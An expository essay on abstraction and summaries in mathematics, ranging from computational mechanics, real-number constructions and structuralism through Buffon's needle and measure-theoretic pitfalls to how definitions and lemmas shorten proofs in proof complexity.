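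The restriction to predictive models matters because a process can take less memory to generate than to predict. Suppose a clerk behind a screen tosses a fair coin once a minute and rings a bell at every second head. The clerk has to remember only whether the next head will ring the bell, which takes one binary digit. A listener hears the bell but can't see the coin. After n silent minutes since the last ring, the chance that the next head will ring the bell is n/(n + 1), so the chance of a ring in the next minute is half of that: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, never repeating. The listener therefore needs a separate state for every possible length of silence. There are infinitely many of these states, and their statistical complexity is about 2.7 binary digits.

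*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats predicting a process and reproducing it as the same task, and describes statistical complexity as the minimum information needed to reproduce the process. The clerk is a counterexample, because one bit is enough to reproduce the bell. The description holds only for devices whose memory depends solely on past output.

The example also shows that the outside of a thing can be more complex than the inside, contrary to an assumption that makes Ruthenis's account attractive. A person who knows how the bell works and can see the coin has less to keep track of than someone who predicts perfectly from the sound alone.

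Rosas and colleagues illustrate their theory with a robot and a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. According to the paper, instead of tracking the order, the robot can track only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

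The counts are enough only on the first pass through the deck. After thirteen moves without a shuffle, the first card returns and the colours repeat in the same order. A robot that saw red then black has the same counts as one that saw black then red, but needs different predictions for the second pass, so the counts alone are a lossy summary. If the deck has six red cards and seven black ones, keeping track of the order takes 3,431 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion. *Computational Mechanics* describes the general problem, in which someone who needs to predict only a few steps ahead can use fewer states by merging histories whose futures differ later.

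### Two constructions of the real numbers

Like two machines with the same behaviour, different constructions of the real numbers can behave identically. Dedekind's construction uses cuts, which are sets of fractions. Another uses *Cauchy sequences*, which are sequences of fractions whose terms eventually stay as close together as anyone likes. For example, the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … closes in on the square root of 2. Two such sequences represent the same real number if the difference between them shrinks to zero, and the real number is the set of all sequences that represent it.

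The two constructions produce very different sets. The cut for √2 contains fractions such as 1, while the other construction's √2 contains sequences. Yet both constructions yield a *complete ordered field*, meaning that the numbers obey the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, as well as the law about least upper bounds from Metamath's list.

Any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic, meaning that their members can be paired off so that sums, products and order correspond. The pairing first matches the 0 and 1 of one field with the 0 and 1 of the other. Adding, subtracting and dividing these extends it to all fractions. Each number in a complete ordered field is the least upper bound of the fractions below it, so it is paired with the least upper bound of the same fractions in the other field. A statement about addition, multiplication and order is therefore true of the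 cuts exactly when it is true of the sequences.

So this list of laws is an interface that determines the whole behaviour. Without the law about least upper bounds, the fractions alone would satisfy the list, and it wouldn't settle whether √2 exists. Mathematicians often want a list that many different things satisfy. The laws for a *group*, a collection whose members combine in an orderly way, fit the rotations of a cube as well as the integers under addition. Avigad (2023), in *The design of mathematical language*, gives two purposes for reasoning from such lists: it lets people ignore details that an argument doesn't use, and it makes the argument apply to everything that satisfies the list.

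Avigad also quotes an 1888 letter in which Dedekind declined to say that an irrational number *is* its cut. Dedekind preferred to think of the number as something new that the mind creates to correspond to the cut, because some things people say about cuts would sound very strange if said about numbers. According to Avigad, the practice that grew out of Dedekind's work is to give one construction to show that something satisfies the laws, and then to use only the laws, as Metamath's contributors did.

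### Is 1 a member of 2?

In von Neumann's version of the natural numbers, 1 is a member of 2, but no one needs to know this to do arithmetic. Benacerraf builds an argument on such facts in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965).

He imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their fathers then tell them which of the sets they already know are the numbers. Ernie learns von Neumann's version, while Johnny learns that the number after x is the set containing only x. Both can prove all the usual laws of arithmetic, and both can count marbles. But they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie says it is, because his 17 contains every smaller number, and Johnny says it isn't, because his 17 contains only 16.

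If the number 3 were a particular set, at least one of the boys would be wrong about which set it was. But both definitions meet every requirement for a definition of number, so nothing could show who was wrong. Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not sets.

Ernie and Johnny agree that 1 is a member of 2, but their agreement doesn't make this a fact about numbers. If a third child used Johnny's sets but swapped the sets that stand for 1 and 2, and adjusted "the next number" to match, arithmetic would work as before and 1 would no longer be a member of 2. By the test at the start of this section, the laws of arithmetic do not determine whether 1 is a member of 2, because this is true in some systems that satisfy them and false in others.

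The best-known reply is *structuralism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* traces it to Benacerraf's own suggestion that numbers are positions in a structure. On this view, 3 is like the position of goalkeeper, which different people can fill, and it makes no sense to ask for the position's shoe size. Stewart Shapiro holds that such structures exist independently of anything that fills them. Geoffrey Hellman, developing an idea of Hilary Putnam's, does without such structures and reads "2 + 3 = 5" as a claim about every possible system that satisfies the laws of arithmetic.

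Both versions have difficulties. If no system could satisfy the laws, Hellman's reading would also make "2 + 3 = 6" true, so he has to assume that such a system is possible. Shapiro's critics point to the complex numbers i and −i. Exchanging them throughout leaves every law intact, so they seem to occupy the same position, but they are two numbers. Some structuralists answer that the symbol i should count as part of the structure, and others answer that two positions can be distinct without differing in any property.

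The argument about memory depends only on Ernie and Johnny agreeing on every statement of arithmetic, not on settling this question. Because they agree, a person who has forgotten both constructions is no worse at arithmetic than either boy.

The philosopher W. V. Quine had held that any endless sequence would do for the numbers, provided that each member had only finitely many before it. Benacerraf replies that people must also be able to work out which of two numbers is larger, though he admits that he cannot rigorously prove this requirement. He describes a sequence that alternates between two lists of positive integers, one containing the code numbers of the logically valid formulas of a certain kind and the other containing all remaining positive integers. No program can decide in general which formulas are valid, so no program can always tell which of two integers comes later in the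 combined sequence. The sequence has exactly the same structure as 1, 2, 3, …, but it would be useless for counting to a person with finite time.

### Hiding the representation in a program

Programmers can enforce the restraint that mathematicians exercise by habit. *Abstraction and parametricity* equates abstraction with *information hiding*, which means putting an interface around each component so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on the details inside. For example, a programmer might store a complex number as two coordinates, x and y, or as a distance r from zero and an angle θ. If other programmers can only add numbers, multiply them and read off the results, the first programmer can switch from one form to the other without telling them.

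The guarantee that nothing changes is called *representation independence*. To prove it, we pair (x, y) with (r, θ) whenever x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ, then check that each operation in the interface turns paired inputs into paired outputs. Any program that uses only those operations, however long, then ends with paired results too. John Reynolds proved a general theorem of this kind, which *Theorems for free* states as "terms evaluated in related environments yield related values".

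The theorem also lets people draw conclusions about a function without reading its code. Suppose a function has to work on lists of anything, so it can't examine the items. It can reverse a list or drop every second item, but it can't pick out odd numbers. Adding 1 to every item and then applying the function must therefore give the same result as applying the function and then adding 1. With reversal, [1, 2, 3] becomes [4, 3, 2] in either order. Picking out the odd numbers fails this test because adding 1 first gives [3], while adding 1 afterwards gives [2, 4].

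The guarantee covers only what passes through the interface. Multiplying is easier with distances and angles, and adding is easier with coordinates, so a user might detect the switch by timing the operations. The two forms also round differently, as the two expressions for 1 − cos x did.

### Most functions have no short description

Nothing so far supports premise 3, the claim that a thing's behaviour has a short description. The description of a black box's behaviour can be enormous. The earlier count for functions of ten binary digits suggested that short descriptions are very rare, and the same reasoning applies to any number of digits.

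There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n binary digits, and each can be written as a table of 2ⁿ binary digits. Fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of these functions can have a binary description at least k digits shorter than its table. Changing the description language can change which functions have short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit, because each description picks out at most one function.

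Counting circuits gives a similar result. Each NAND gate takes its two inputs from the n original digits or from other gates, so there are at most (n + s)^(2s) ways to wire up s gates. With 20 digits and 34,000 gates, this comes to about 2^1,024,000, a negligible fraction of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Almost all functions of 20 digits therefore need more than 34,000 gates. By contrast, a hundred gates are enough to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. For functions of 30 digits, the same count shows that almost all need more than 20 million gates, which confirms Ruthenis's remark that some patterns take millions.

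Even a lossy summary can be far too long to remember. In the earlier example of functions of ten digits, each table is 1,024 digits long. If a description may get up to a tenth of the entries wrong, it covers every table that differs in at most 102 places from the one it produces, which is at most about 2^479 tables. Fewer than one table in thirty thousand has such a description shorter than 530 digits, so tolerating these errors saves about half the length.

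The functions that do compress have some regularity that allows a shorter description. If a function of 20 binary digits depends only on how many of them are 1, 21 digits are enough to specify it, instead of 1,048,576. Divisibility by 3 compresses because only the remainder matters, and cosine compresses because a few laws relate its values to one another.

Chance gives another kind of regularity, but it doesn't shorten the record of what happened. A table of 1,024 entries filled in by tossing a fair coin will almost certainly have no short description. The process has a single causal state, and "a fair coin" is a perfect summary of it for predicting the next toss, but that summary can't be used to find out how the 700th toss landed.

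## How calculus, topology and probability rest on one another

Ruthenis counts calculus, topology and probability theory as layers of abstraction. They are a large-scale test of premise 4, the claim that a summary can be used as a part in further constructions. Today's definitions connect the fields in a less orderly way than the word "layers" suggests, which is a stack with each field resting on the one below.

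### What each field needs

Topology starts with a set of points and a list of its subsets, called the *open* sets. The list must include the empty set, the whole set, every union of open sets and the overlap of any two. On the number line, a set is open if it contains a small interval around each of its points. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. With the endpoints added, the set is no longer open, because every interval around 1 contains numbers above 1.

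These rules are enough to define continuity without using distance. A function is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs that map into it form an open set. As Avigad notes, a function is continuous only relative to a choice of open sets for its inputs and outputs.

A set is *compact* if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them also cover it. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes its endpoints. It isn't compact without them, because the open intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1, from 1/4 to 1 and so on together cover it, but any finite selection of them misses some numbers near 0.

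Compactness often turns an infinite problem into a finite one. Suppose f is continuous on a compact interval. The inputs at which f is below 1 form an open set, and so do those at which it is below 2, below 3 and so on. Together these sets cover the interval. Because the interval is compact, finitely many of them are enough to cover it, so f stays below the largest of the corresponding numbers. The function 1/x is continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1, which is not compact, and it has no upper bound there.

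Calculus needs arithmetic as well as continuity. The derivative of f at x is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h approaches 0, and open sets alone do not define subtraction or division. The integral of f is the limit of the total area of rectangles under its graph as their widths approach 0. For a continuous function on a compact interval, this limit always exists, because compactness ensures that rectangles of a single small width can fit the graph closely across the whole interval.

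The fundamental theorem is the most useful result in calculus. If a continuous function f is the derivative of F, then the integral of f from a to b is F(b) − F(a). Someone who knows F can find the area under f from two values of F, without adding up the areas of rectangles.

Measure theory generalises length, area and volume. It starts with a set and a collection of *measurable* subsets, and a measure gives each of these a size. The size of a union of non-overlapping subsets must equal the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of them. Andrei Kolmogorov based probability on this theory in 1933. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) sets out the modern version, in which a probability space is a set with a measure whose total is 1. Events are measurable subsets, random variables are measurable functions, and expectations (long-run averages) are integrals.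 The first head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss 1, 2, 3, … with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up under the rule for infinite sequences, so a head comes eventually with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

### A network, not a tower

The main dependencies look like this:

```
sets ─────► topology ───────────► calculus
 │                                 ▲    │
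 ├────────► real numbers ──────────┘    │
 │               ▼                      ▼
 └────────► measure theory ─────► probability
```

Topology and measure theory both start from sets and neither needs the other, so these subjects do not form a single sequence in which each builds on the one before. For example, the probability space for a die has six outcomes, and defining it does not require specifying which sets of outcomes are open. The two fields are connected on the number line, where mathematicians usually require every open set to be measurable.

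Calculus also draws on probability. In 1912 Sergei Bernstein used coin tosses to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1. He considered n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and applied f to the proportion of heads. The expected result is a polynomial in x. It is close to f(x) when n is large, because the proportion of heads is then usually close to x. For f(x) = x², the polynomial is x² + x(1 − x)/n, which differs from x² by at most 1/(4n). The fields depend on each other, but this doesn't make individual theorems circular. Bernstein's proof, for example, uses probabilities for a finite number of tosses, which don't depend on calculus.

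The files of Mathlib, the Lean library, also form a network without loops, because Lean doesn't allow circular imports. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that 37.1 per cent of non-redundant imports link files in different top-level folders, such as Algebra, Analysis and Topology. The folders partly reflect contributors' filing habits, so this percentage is only a rough measure of how much the subjects depend on one another.

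### Buffon's needle

In 1777 Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, asked how likely a needle thrown on a floor ruled with parallel lines is to land across a line. According to Brodie's *Buffon's Needle Problem* (1999), he began with a fashionable bet on whether a coin would land entirely within one floor tile.

Let the needle have length l and the lines be a distance d apart, with l no greater than d. Let x be the distance from the needle's centre to the nearest line, and θ the angle between the needle and a perpendicular to the lines. Then x ranges from 0 to d/2 and θ from 0 to π/2 radians, so each throw corresponds to a point in a rectangle of area πd/4.

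1. Assume that all positions and angles are equally likely. The chance of crossing is then the area of the crossing region divided by πd/4. The fact borrowed from measure theory is that areas of separate regions add up, as probabilities must. We don't need to know how to construct area from sets.
2. Half of the needle reaches a distance (l/2) cos θ towards the line, so the needle crosses when x ≤ (l/2) cos θ. This uses the rule from trigonometry that relates cosine to the sides of a right-angled triangle. The series for cosine plays no part.
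3. The crossing region must have an area. Topology provides the reason: cosine is continuous, so the region is *closed*, meaning that its complement is open, and closed sets are measurable. The values of cosine don't matter here.
4. The area of the region is the integral of its height, (l/2) cos θ, from 0 to π/2. This fact comes from measure theory, and we can use it without knowing its proof. Because l is no greater than d, the curve stays inside the rectangle.
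5. The derivative of sine is cosine, so by the fundamental theorem the integral is (l/2)(sin π/2 − sin 0), or l/2. Nobody has to add up thin rectangles.

Dividing by πd/4 gives

(4/πd) ∫₀^{π/2} (l/2) cos θ dθ = 2l/(πd).

If the needle is as long as the gap between the lines, the chance is 2/π, or about 0.637.

A needle longer than the gap changes only the last two steps. At small angles the curve rises above the rectangle, so the height becomes the smaller of d/2 and (l/2) cos θ. For a needle twice as long as the gap, the chance of crossing a line is about 0.837.

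*Buffon's Needle Problem* (Eberl, 2026) proves both cases in the proof checker Isabelle. It shows that the crossing region is closed, and then that it is measurable, before calculating its area. An informal solution would probably skip the proof of measurability.

The same answer can be reached without the fundamental theorem. Brodie takes l = d, measures θ from the lines, and finds the average of sin θ geometrically. If n equally spaced spokes of length 1 from the centre of a circle are laid end to end, they form a regular n-sided polygon, whose height is close to n/π when n is large. The n/2 spokes in the top half of the circle make up one half of the polygon, from bottom to top, so their average height is about (n/π)/(n/2), which is 2/π.

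In 1860 Joseph-Émile Barbier found an argument that doesn't use angles. When someone throws a wire onto a floor ruled with parallel lines a distance d apart, short sections of equal length contribute equally to the expected number of crossings, whatever the shape of the wire. A circle of diameter d always meets the lines twice, and its length is πd, so a wire of length l makes 2l/(πd) crossings on average. A straight needle no longer than d can cross only once, except with probability zero, so this average is also its chance of crossing.

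People sometimes estimate π by throwing needles, or simulating the throws, and finding the proportion that cross a line. Brodie points out that the usual computer simulation is circular, because the program multiplies a random number by π to pick a random angle in radians.

### Calculus before its foundations

Buffon could use areas and probabilities to solve the problem without a theory of probability spaces or a general theory of topological spaces. Kolmogorov defined probability spaces more than 150 years later, and Felix Hausdorff's general theory of topological spaces dates from 1914.

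Calculus has a similar history. To find the rate at which x² changes, Newton increased x by a small amount o. The square grows by 2xo + o², and dividing by o gives 2x + o. Newton then dropped the remaining o, leaving 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that o can't be nonzero when we divide by it and then zero when we drop it.

Berkeley was right that the argument was flawed, but its answer was correct, and people went on using calculus successfully. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to predict that Halley's comet would come closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so in mid-March, after an orbit of about 76 years.

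Augustin-Louis Cauchy put limits at the centre of calculus in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass later gave them their modern definition. The limit of f(x) as x approaches a is b if, for every positive ε, there is a positive δ such that f(x) is within ε of b whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it. This definition answers Berkeley's objection, since 2x + o has the limit 2x as o approaches 0 and o never has to equal 0. Dedekind published his construction of the real numbers in 1872, about two centuries after Newton's first work on calculus.

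Working without foundations did cause some mistakes. Cauchy's 1821 book includes a false theorem that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a function, that function is continuous. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample:

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

The sum is x/2 for every x between −π and π, but drops to 0 at π. Mathematicians repaired the theorem by requiring *uniform* convergence, which means that for any margin of error, some fixed number of terms is enough at every x.

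As with cosine, the summary of the real numbers came before the low-level description. People in the eighteenth century couldn't have relied on a construction of the real numbers, because nobody had one. This is good evidence for premise 2, that most uses of a thing depend only on its outside behaviour.

Mathematicians had also developed the main components of probability theory before Kolmogorov set out its axioms. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes his 62-page book as an exposition rather than a research contribution. Émile Borel had introduced the addition rule for infinite sequences of events into probability in 1909, and Maurice Fréchet had freed measure and integration from geometry.

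Mathematicians can also replace the foundations and keep the calculus. In *type theory*, every expression belongs to a type, such as "natural number" or "function from real numbers to real numbers". Asking whether 1 is a member of 2 is then a grammatical error. Avigad describes set theory and type theory as "alternative implementations of mathematics".

Isabelle and Lean use different versions of type theory, and Buffon's problem has a proof in each. The formula for long needles contains an arcsine in the Lean community's *Archive.Wiedijk100Theorems.BuffonsNeedle* and an arccosine in Eberl's Isabelle proof. The formulas agree because the two angles add up to π/2. Metamath's contributors have proved the fundamental theorem of calculus from ZFC.

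### Avigad on modularity

In *Modularity in mathematics*, Avigad (2017) compares mathematics to a well-designed computer program. A system is *modular* to the extent that it divides into components that interact only through small interfaces. Programmers can then understand, test, replace and reuse the components separately.

Avigad treats the statement of a theorem as the interface to its proof. Anyone can use the theorem knowing only what it states and that somebody has proved it. Definitions hide information too. The definition of a limit requires that a suitable δ exist for every ε but doesn't give a way to find it, and the rules of calculus let people work with limits without knowing how to find δ.

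One of Avigad's examples is Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime number that doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. With a = 2 and p = 7, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. Leonhard Euler published a proof in 1761 that works directly with powers and remainders and is more than a hundred lines long.

The modern proof uses groups. The nonzero remainders on division by 7 are the numbers 1 to 6, which form a group under multiplication if we replace each product with its remainder. The powers of 2 form a smaller group, {1, 2, 4}, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1. Multiplying these three numbers by 3 gives {3, 6, 5}, the rest of the larger group. For any p and a, multiplied copies of the smaller group fill the larger one in this way without overlapping, so the size of the smaller group divides p − 1. Here 3 divides 6, so 2⁶ = (2³)² leaves the same remainder as 1²,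 which is 1.

Euler's proof contains much of this reasoning, but it depends on details of arithmetic. The modern argument uses only the laws for groups, so it shows that the size of any group inside a finite group divides the size of the whole. It also applies to the 24 rotations of a cube, where quarter turns about one axis form a group of four.

Avigad uses such cases to explain why an abstraction that makes one proof clearer is often useful elsewhere. He attributes both benefits to leaving out details the argument doesn't need. This adds to Ruthenis's account, which explains why a limited reasoner would want summaries but not why the same summary should work in so many places.

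The essay supports these claims with worked examples and comparisons with software. Avigad relies on intuitions about which proofs are simpler and says that more detailed work is needed. He also stresses that choosing what to hide takes judgement. nLab's *abstraction* makes a similar point about "centipede mathematics", the practice of removing as many properties from a concept as possible while it still works. It recommends looking for the right level of generality, which may not be the greatest.

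Abstraction can hide information that people need. Avigad notes that people who calculate integrals numerically need to know how fast an approximation converges, which the ordinary definition of a limit leaves out. For example, the cosine series converges to cosine, and the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … converges to π/4. But six terms of the first gave cos 75° to seven decimal places, while the second takes about a thousand terms to give π to within 0.001.

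### Three leaks

In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. There are at least three natural ways to choose the chord:

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
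- Choose a random distance from the centre, between 0 and 1, and draw the chord at that distance. The distance has to be less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The point has to land in a disc with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The phrase "a random chord" leaves out the procedure for choosing the chord, and the procedure changes the answer. Kolmogorov's definition requires a measure from the start, so Bertrand's question becomes three questions with three answers. The definition doesn't determine which measure fits a real experiment. In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that if someone throws straws at a circle on the floor without aiming, the probabilities shouldn't change when the circle is slightly moved or resized. Of the three answers, only 1/2 meets this condition.

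Buffon's answer also depends on a choice of measure. It assumes that all angles θ are equally likely. If all values of cos θ between 0 and 1 were equally likely instead, the average of cos θ would be 1/2, and a needle as long as the gap would cross a line with probability 0.5 rather than 0.637.

Another leak comes from assuming that every set of points has a length, area or volume. Take a circle of circumference 1 and put two points in the same family if a rational fraction of a full turn carries one to the other. The axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, lets us form a set V containing one point from each family. Rotating V by every rational fraction of a turn gives an infinite sequence of copies that fill the circle without overlapping. If V had length 0, the copies would have total length 0, and if V had a positive length, their total would be infinite. Neither equals 1, so V can't have a length.

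In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and, using only rotations and shifts, reassemble them into two balls of the original size. This would be impossible if every piece had a volume.

The usual solution is to assign sizes only to measurable sets and to check that a set is measurable before using its size, as in the third step of the needle calculation. Another option is to weaken the axiom of choice. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that a weaker axiom is compatible with every set of real numbers being measurable (assuming that ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent). Most mathematicians keep the full axiom and check for measurability.

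The remaining leak involves integrals over a square. In 1920 Wacław Sierpiński showed that, if the *continuum hypothesis* is true, there is a function f(x, y) that gives different answers when integrated over x and then y than when integrated over y and then x. The hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Order doesn't matter when adding up a table of numbers, since totalling the rows first or the columns first gives the same result.

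If the continuum hypothesis holds, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be reordered so that each has only *countably* many before it (no more than there are natural numbers). Let f(x, y) be 1 if x comes before y in this order and 0 otherwise. For any fixed y, only countably many values of x come before it. A countable set has length 0, so integrating f over x gives 0, and integrating the result over y still gives 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so integrating f over y gives 1, and integrating the result over x still gives 1.

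Fubini's theorem, which lets people change the order of integration, avoids this problem by requiring f to be measurable on the whole square. Sierpiński's function is measurable along every horizontal and vertical line but not on the square. In 1980 Harvey Friedman showed that ZFC is also consistent with there being no bounded function whose two iterated integrals exist and differ, so the axioms don't settle whether such a function exists. Functions given by ordinary formulas are measurable, so people who integrate them don't run into this problem.

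## Why definitions and lemmas shorten proofs

In principle, mathematicians could write out every proof in calculus, topology or probability without using defined terms or citing earlier theorems. The proofs would establish the same facts, but they would be longer. Doing without a general theorem usually lengthens a proof far more than doing without a defined term.

### Definitions can always be expanded

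In a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, we can define "x divides y" to mean that x · z = y for some z, and "x is prime" to mean that x isn't 1 and that only 1 and x divide it. Each definition is *explicit*, meaning that it equates a new expression with a formula in the vocabulary we already have. Fully expanded, "7 is prime" means that 7 isn't 1 and that, for every y, if y · z = 7 for some z, then y is 1 or 7.

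An explicit definition never makes new theorems provable in the old vocabulary. If a proof uses the word "prime" but ends in a statement without it, we can replace "x is prime" with its defining formula throughout. The definition then becomes a statement of the form "A if and only if A", which is true by logic alone. Every other step still follows, because the rules of logic apply to all formulas alike. This gives a longer proof of the same statement, so the definition only shortened the original proof.

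Naming an object takes more care than naming a property. Someone who writes "let q be the number for which 0 · q = 1" can deduce that 0 = 1, since 0 · q is also 0. Mathematicians therefore have to prove that exactly one object fits a description before they name it.

The *wrapped length* of a definition or proof is its length when it may use names defined earlier. Its *unwrapped length* is its length with every name expanded into primitive symbols. Unwrapped length can grow exponentially as definitions pile up. For example, say two people are linked at level 0 if they know each other, and at level k + 1 if some person is linked to both of them at level k. Ten definitions reach level 10, which means a chain of 1,024 acquaintances. Expanding those definitions produces 1,024 copies of "know each other".

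Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, describes a way around this that he credits to Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff. Say that x and y are linked at level k + 1 if there is a z such that, for all u and v, if (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), then u and v are linked at level k. The condition for level k now appears only once, so each level adds a few dozen symbols instead of doubling the total. As with Bourbaki's number 1, the unwrapped length depends heavily on the phrasing of the definition.

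### Trees and shared storage

Proofs can become much longer in the same way. In a *tree*, as Pudlak explains, each line can support only one later line, so a result used twice has to be proved twice. In a *sequence*, later lines can cite an earlier line any number of times. Suppose a proof consists of thirty *lemmas*, which are results proved for use in other proofs. Each takes 20 steps and cites the previous lemma twice. The proof has 600 steps as a sequence but more than 21 billion as a tree, because the tree repeats the first lemma about 537 million times.

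Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, represent a proof as a network in which each statement appears once, with arrows leading to it from the statements that support it. They note that Mathlib has this structure. Storing the thirty lemmas this way keeps every step and removes only the repetition. The tree format repeats a statement's proof each time the statement is used, which produces the 21 billion steps, as well as the trillions of steps in Metamath's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 when theorems can't be reused.

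Even proofs that must be written as trees can usually avoid the explosion in length. Pudlak shows that with ordinary rules, such as *modus ponens* (from A and "if A then B", infer B), a tree need only be *polynomially* longer than a sequence, meaning its length is at most some fixed power of the sequence's length. One method is to prove A, then "A and B", then "A and B and C", instead of proving A, B and C separately. Each line contains everything proved so far, so it only has to support the next one.

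This method requires long lines. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (De Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the length of each line is limited, some contradictory formulas have no tree-shaped refutation of polynomial length. Sharing parts of a proof has limits too. *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic* (Jeřábek, 2023) considers a logic whose only connective is "if … then" and which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. It proves that some theorems of this logic need exponentially long proofs even when the proofs share their parts.

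### What names save on their own

Logicians can isolate the effect of names in *propositional logic*, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all". A *Frege system* proves formulas of this logic from a few axiom patterns using rules such as modus ponens. *Extended Frege* adds abbreviations by letting people define a new variable as equivalent to any formula they choose (*Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs*, 2026).

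Suppose we want to write a formula saying that an odd number of 64 switches are on, using only "and", "or" and "not". For two switches a and b, this means exactly one is on, which we can write as "(a and not b) or (not a and b)". To include a third switch, we substitute this whole formula for a and the third switch for b. Because a appears twice, each added switch roughly doubles the formula's length, and the formula for all 64 mentions switches about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ times. If we name each intermediate result, we can write its name instead of copying its formula, and 63 short definitions are enough.

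We can also shorten the formula without names by combining the switches in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on for six rounds. Each round multiplies the length by four, so the final formula mentions switches only 4,096 times. Most of the length that names seemed to save came from arranging the original formula badly.

Nobody knows whether proofs can always be rearranged in this way. Abbreviations can shorten a propositional proof at most exponentially. The open question is whether any family of *tautologies*, formulas true whatever values their variables take, has polynomial-length proofs in extended Frege systems but not in Frege systems. Pudlak listed this as open in 1998, and it was still open in December 2026. Such a family would show that Frege systems need very long proofs for some tautologies, but even that is listed as unproved in Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and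 proof complexity* (2026), a page of unsolved problems. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) likewise presents limits on what both systems can prove efficiently as conjectures.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related problem, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result doesn't settle the question about proofs.

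Part of the difficulty is finding a good candidate. The pigeonhole principle, that two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes, once looked promising. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow found short extended Frege proofs of it in 1979, but in 1987 Samuel Buss found Frege proofs of polynomial length. According to *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025), later work eliminated many other candidates, and researchers also lack techniques for proving that Frege proofs must be long.

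The question resembles the one about trees and sharing. *AC^0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard* (2025) describes the lines of a Frege proof as formulas and those of an extended Frege proof as essentially circuits. A circuit can use one gate's output in many places, whereas a formula has to repeat that part each time. Whether circuits can be much smaller than formulas is also an open problem, and Pudlak notes that nobody had shown that solving either problem would solve the other.

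### Ten lemmas in place of 1,024 steps

Names and sharing avoid repetition. A general lemma can also avoid the need to work through many different cases. Suppose that a property P holds for 0 and that, for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). A direct proof of P(1024) proves P(1), P(2) and so on in turn, which takes 1,024 steps. Sharing doesn't help, because no two steps are the same.

The alternative is to prove general lemmas:

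1. For every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2). To prove this, apply the premise to x and then to x + 1.
2. For every x, P(x) implies P(x + 4). Apply lemma 1 to x and then to x + 2.
3. For every x, P(x) implies P(x + 8). Apply lemma 2 to x and then to x + 4.

The tenth lemma is that P(x) implies P(x + 1024), and taking x = 0 gives P(1024). Apart from some simple addition, the proof takes a few dozen steps.

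No direct proof can skip any of the 1,024 steps. Suppose a proof leaves out the step from P(600) to P(601). If P were true only of the numbers up to 600, every fact the proof uses would be true, but P(1024) would be false. Buss (2012) uses this kind of argument in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* to show that some proofs without general lemmas have to be enormous.

We can also shorten the chain of ten lemmas. Call k *good* if, for every y, P(y) implies P(y + 2ᵏ). The original premise shows that 0 is good, and the doubling argument shows that if k is good, so is k + 1. "Good" therefore meets the same two conditions as P. Call k *very good* if, for every good y, y + 2ᵏ is also good. The same argument shows that 0 is very good and that k + 1 is very good whenever k is.

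If k is very good, then 2ᵏ is good, because 0 is good. Each new property defined in this way lets us take another power of two. With six such properties, 0 has the sixth, so 1 has the fifth, 2 has the fourth, 4 has the third, 16 has the second (very good) and 65,536 has the first (good). So P holds for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. This proof fits on a few pages, while a direct proof would need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps.

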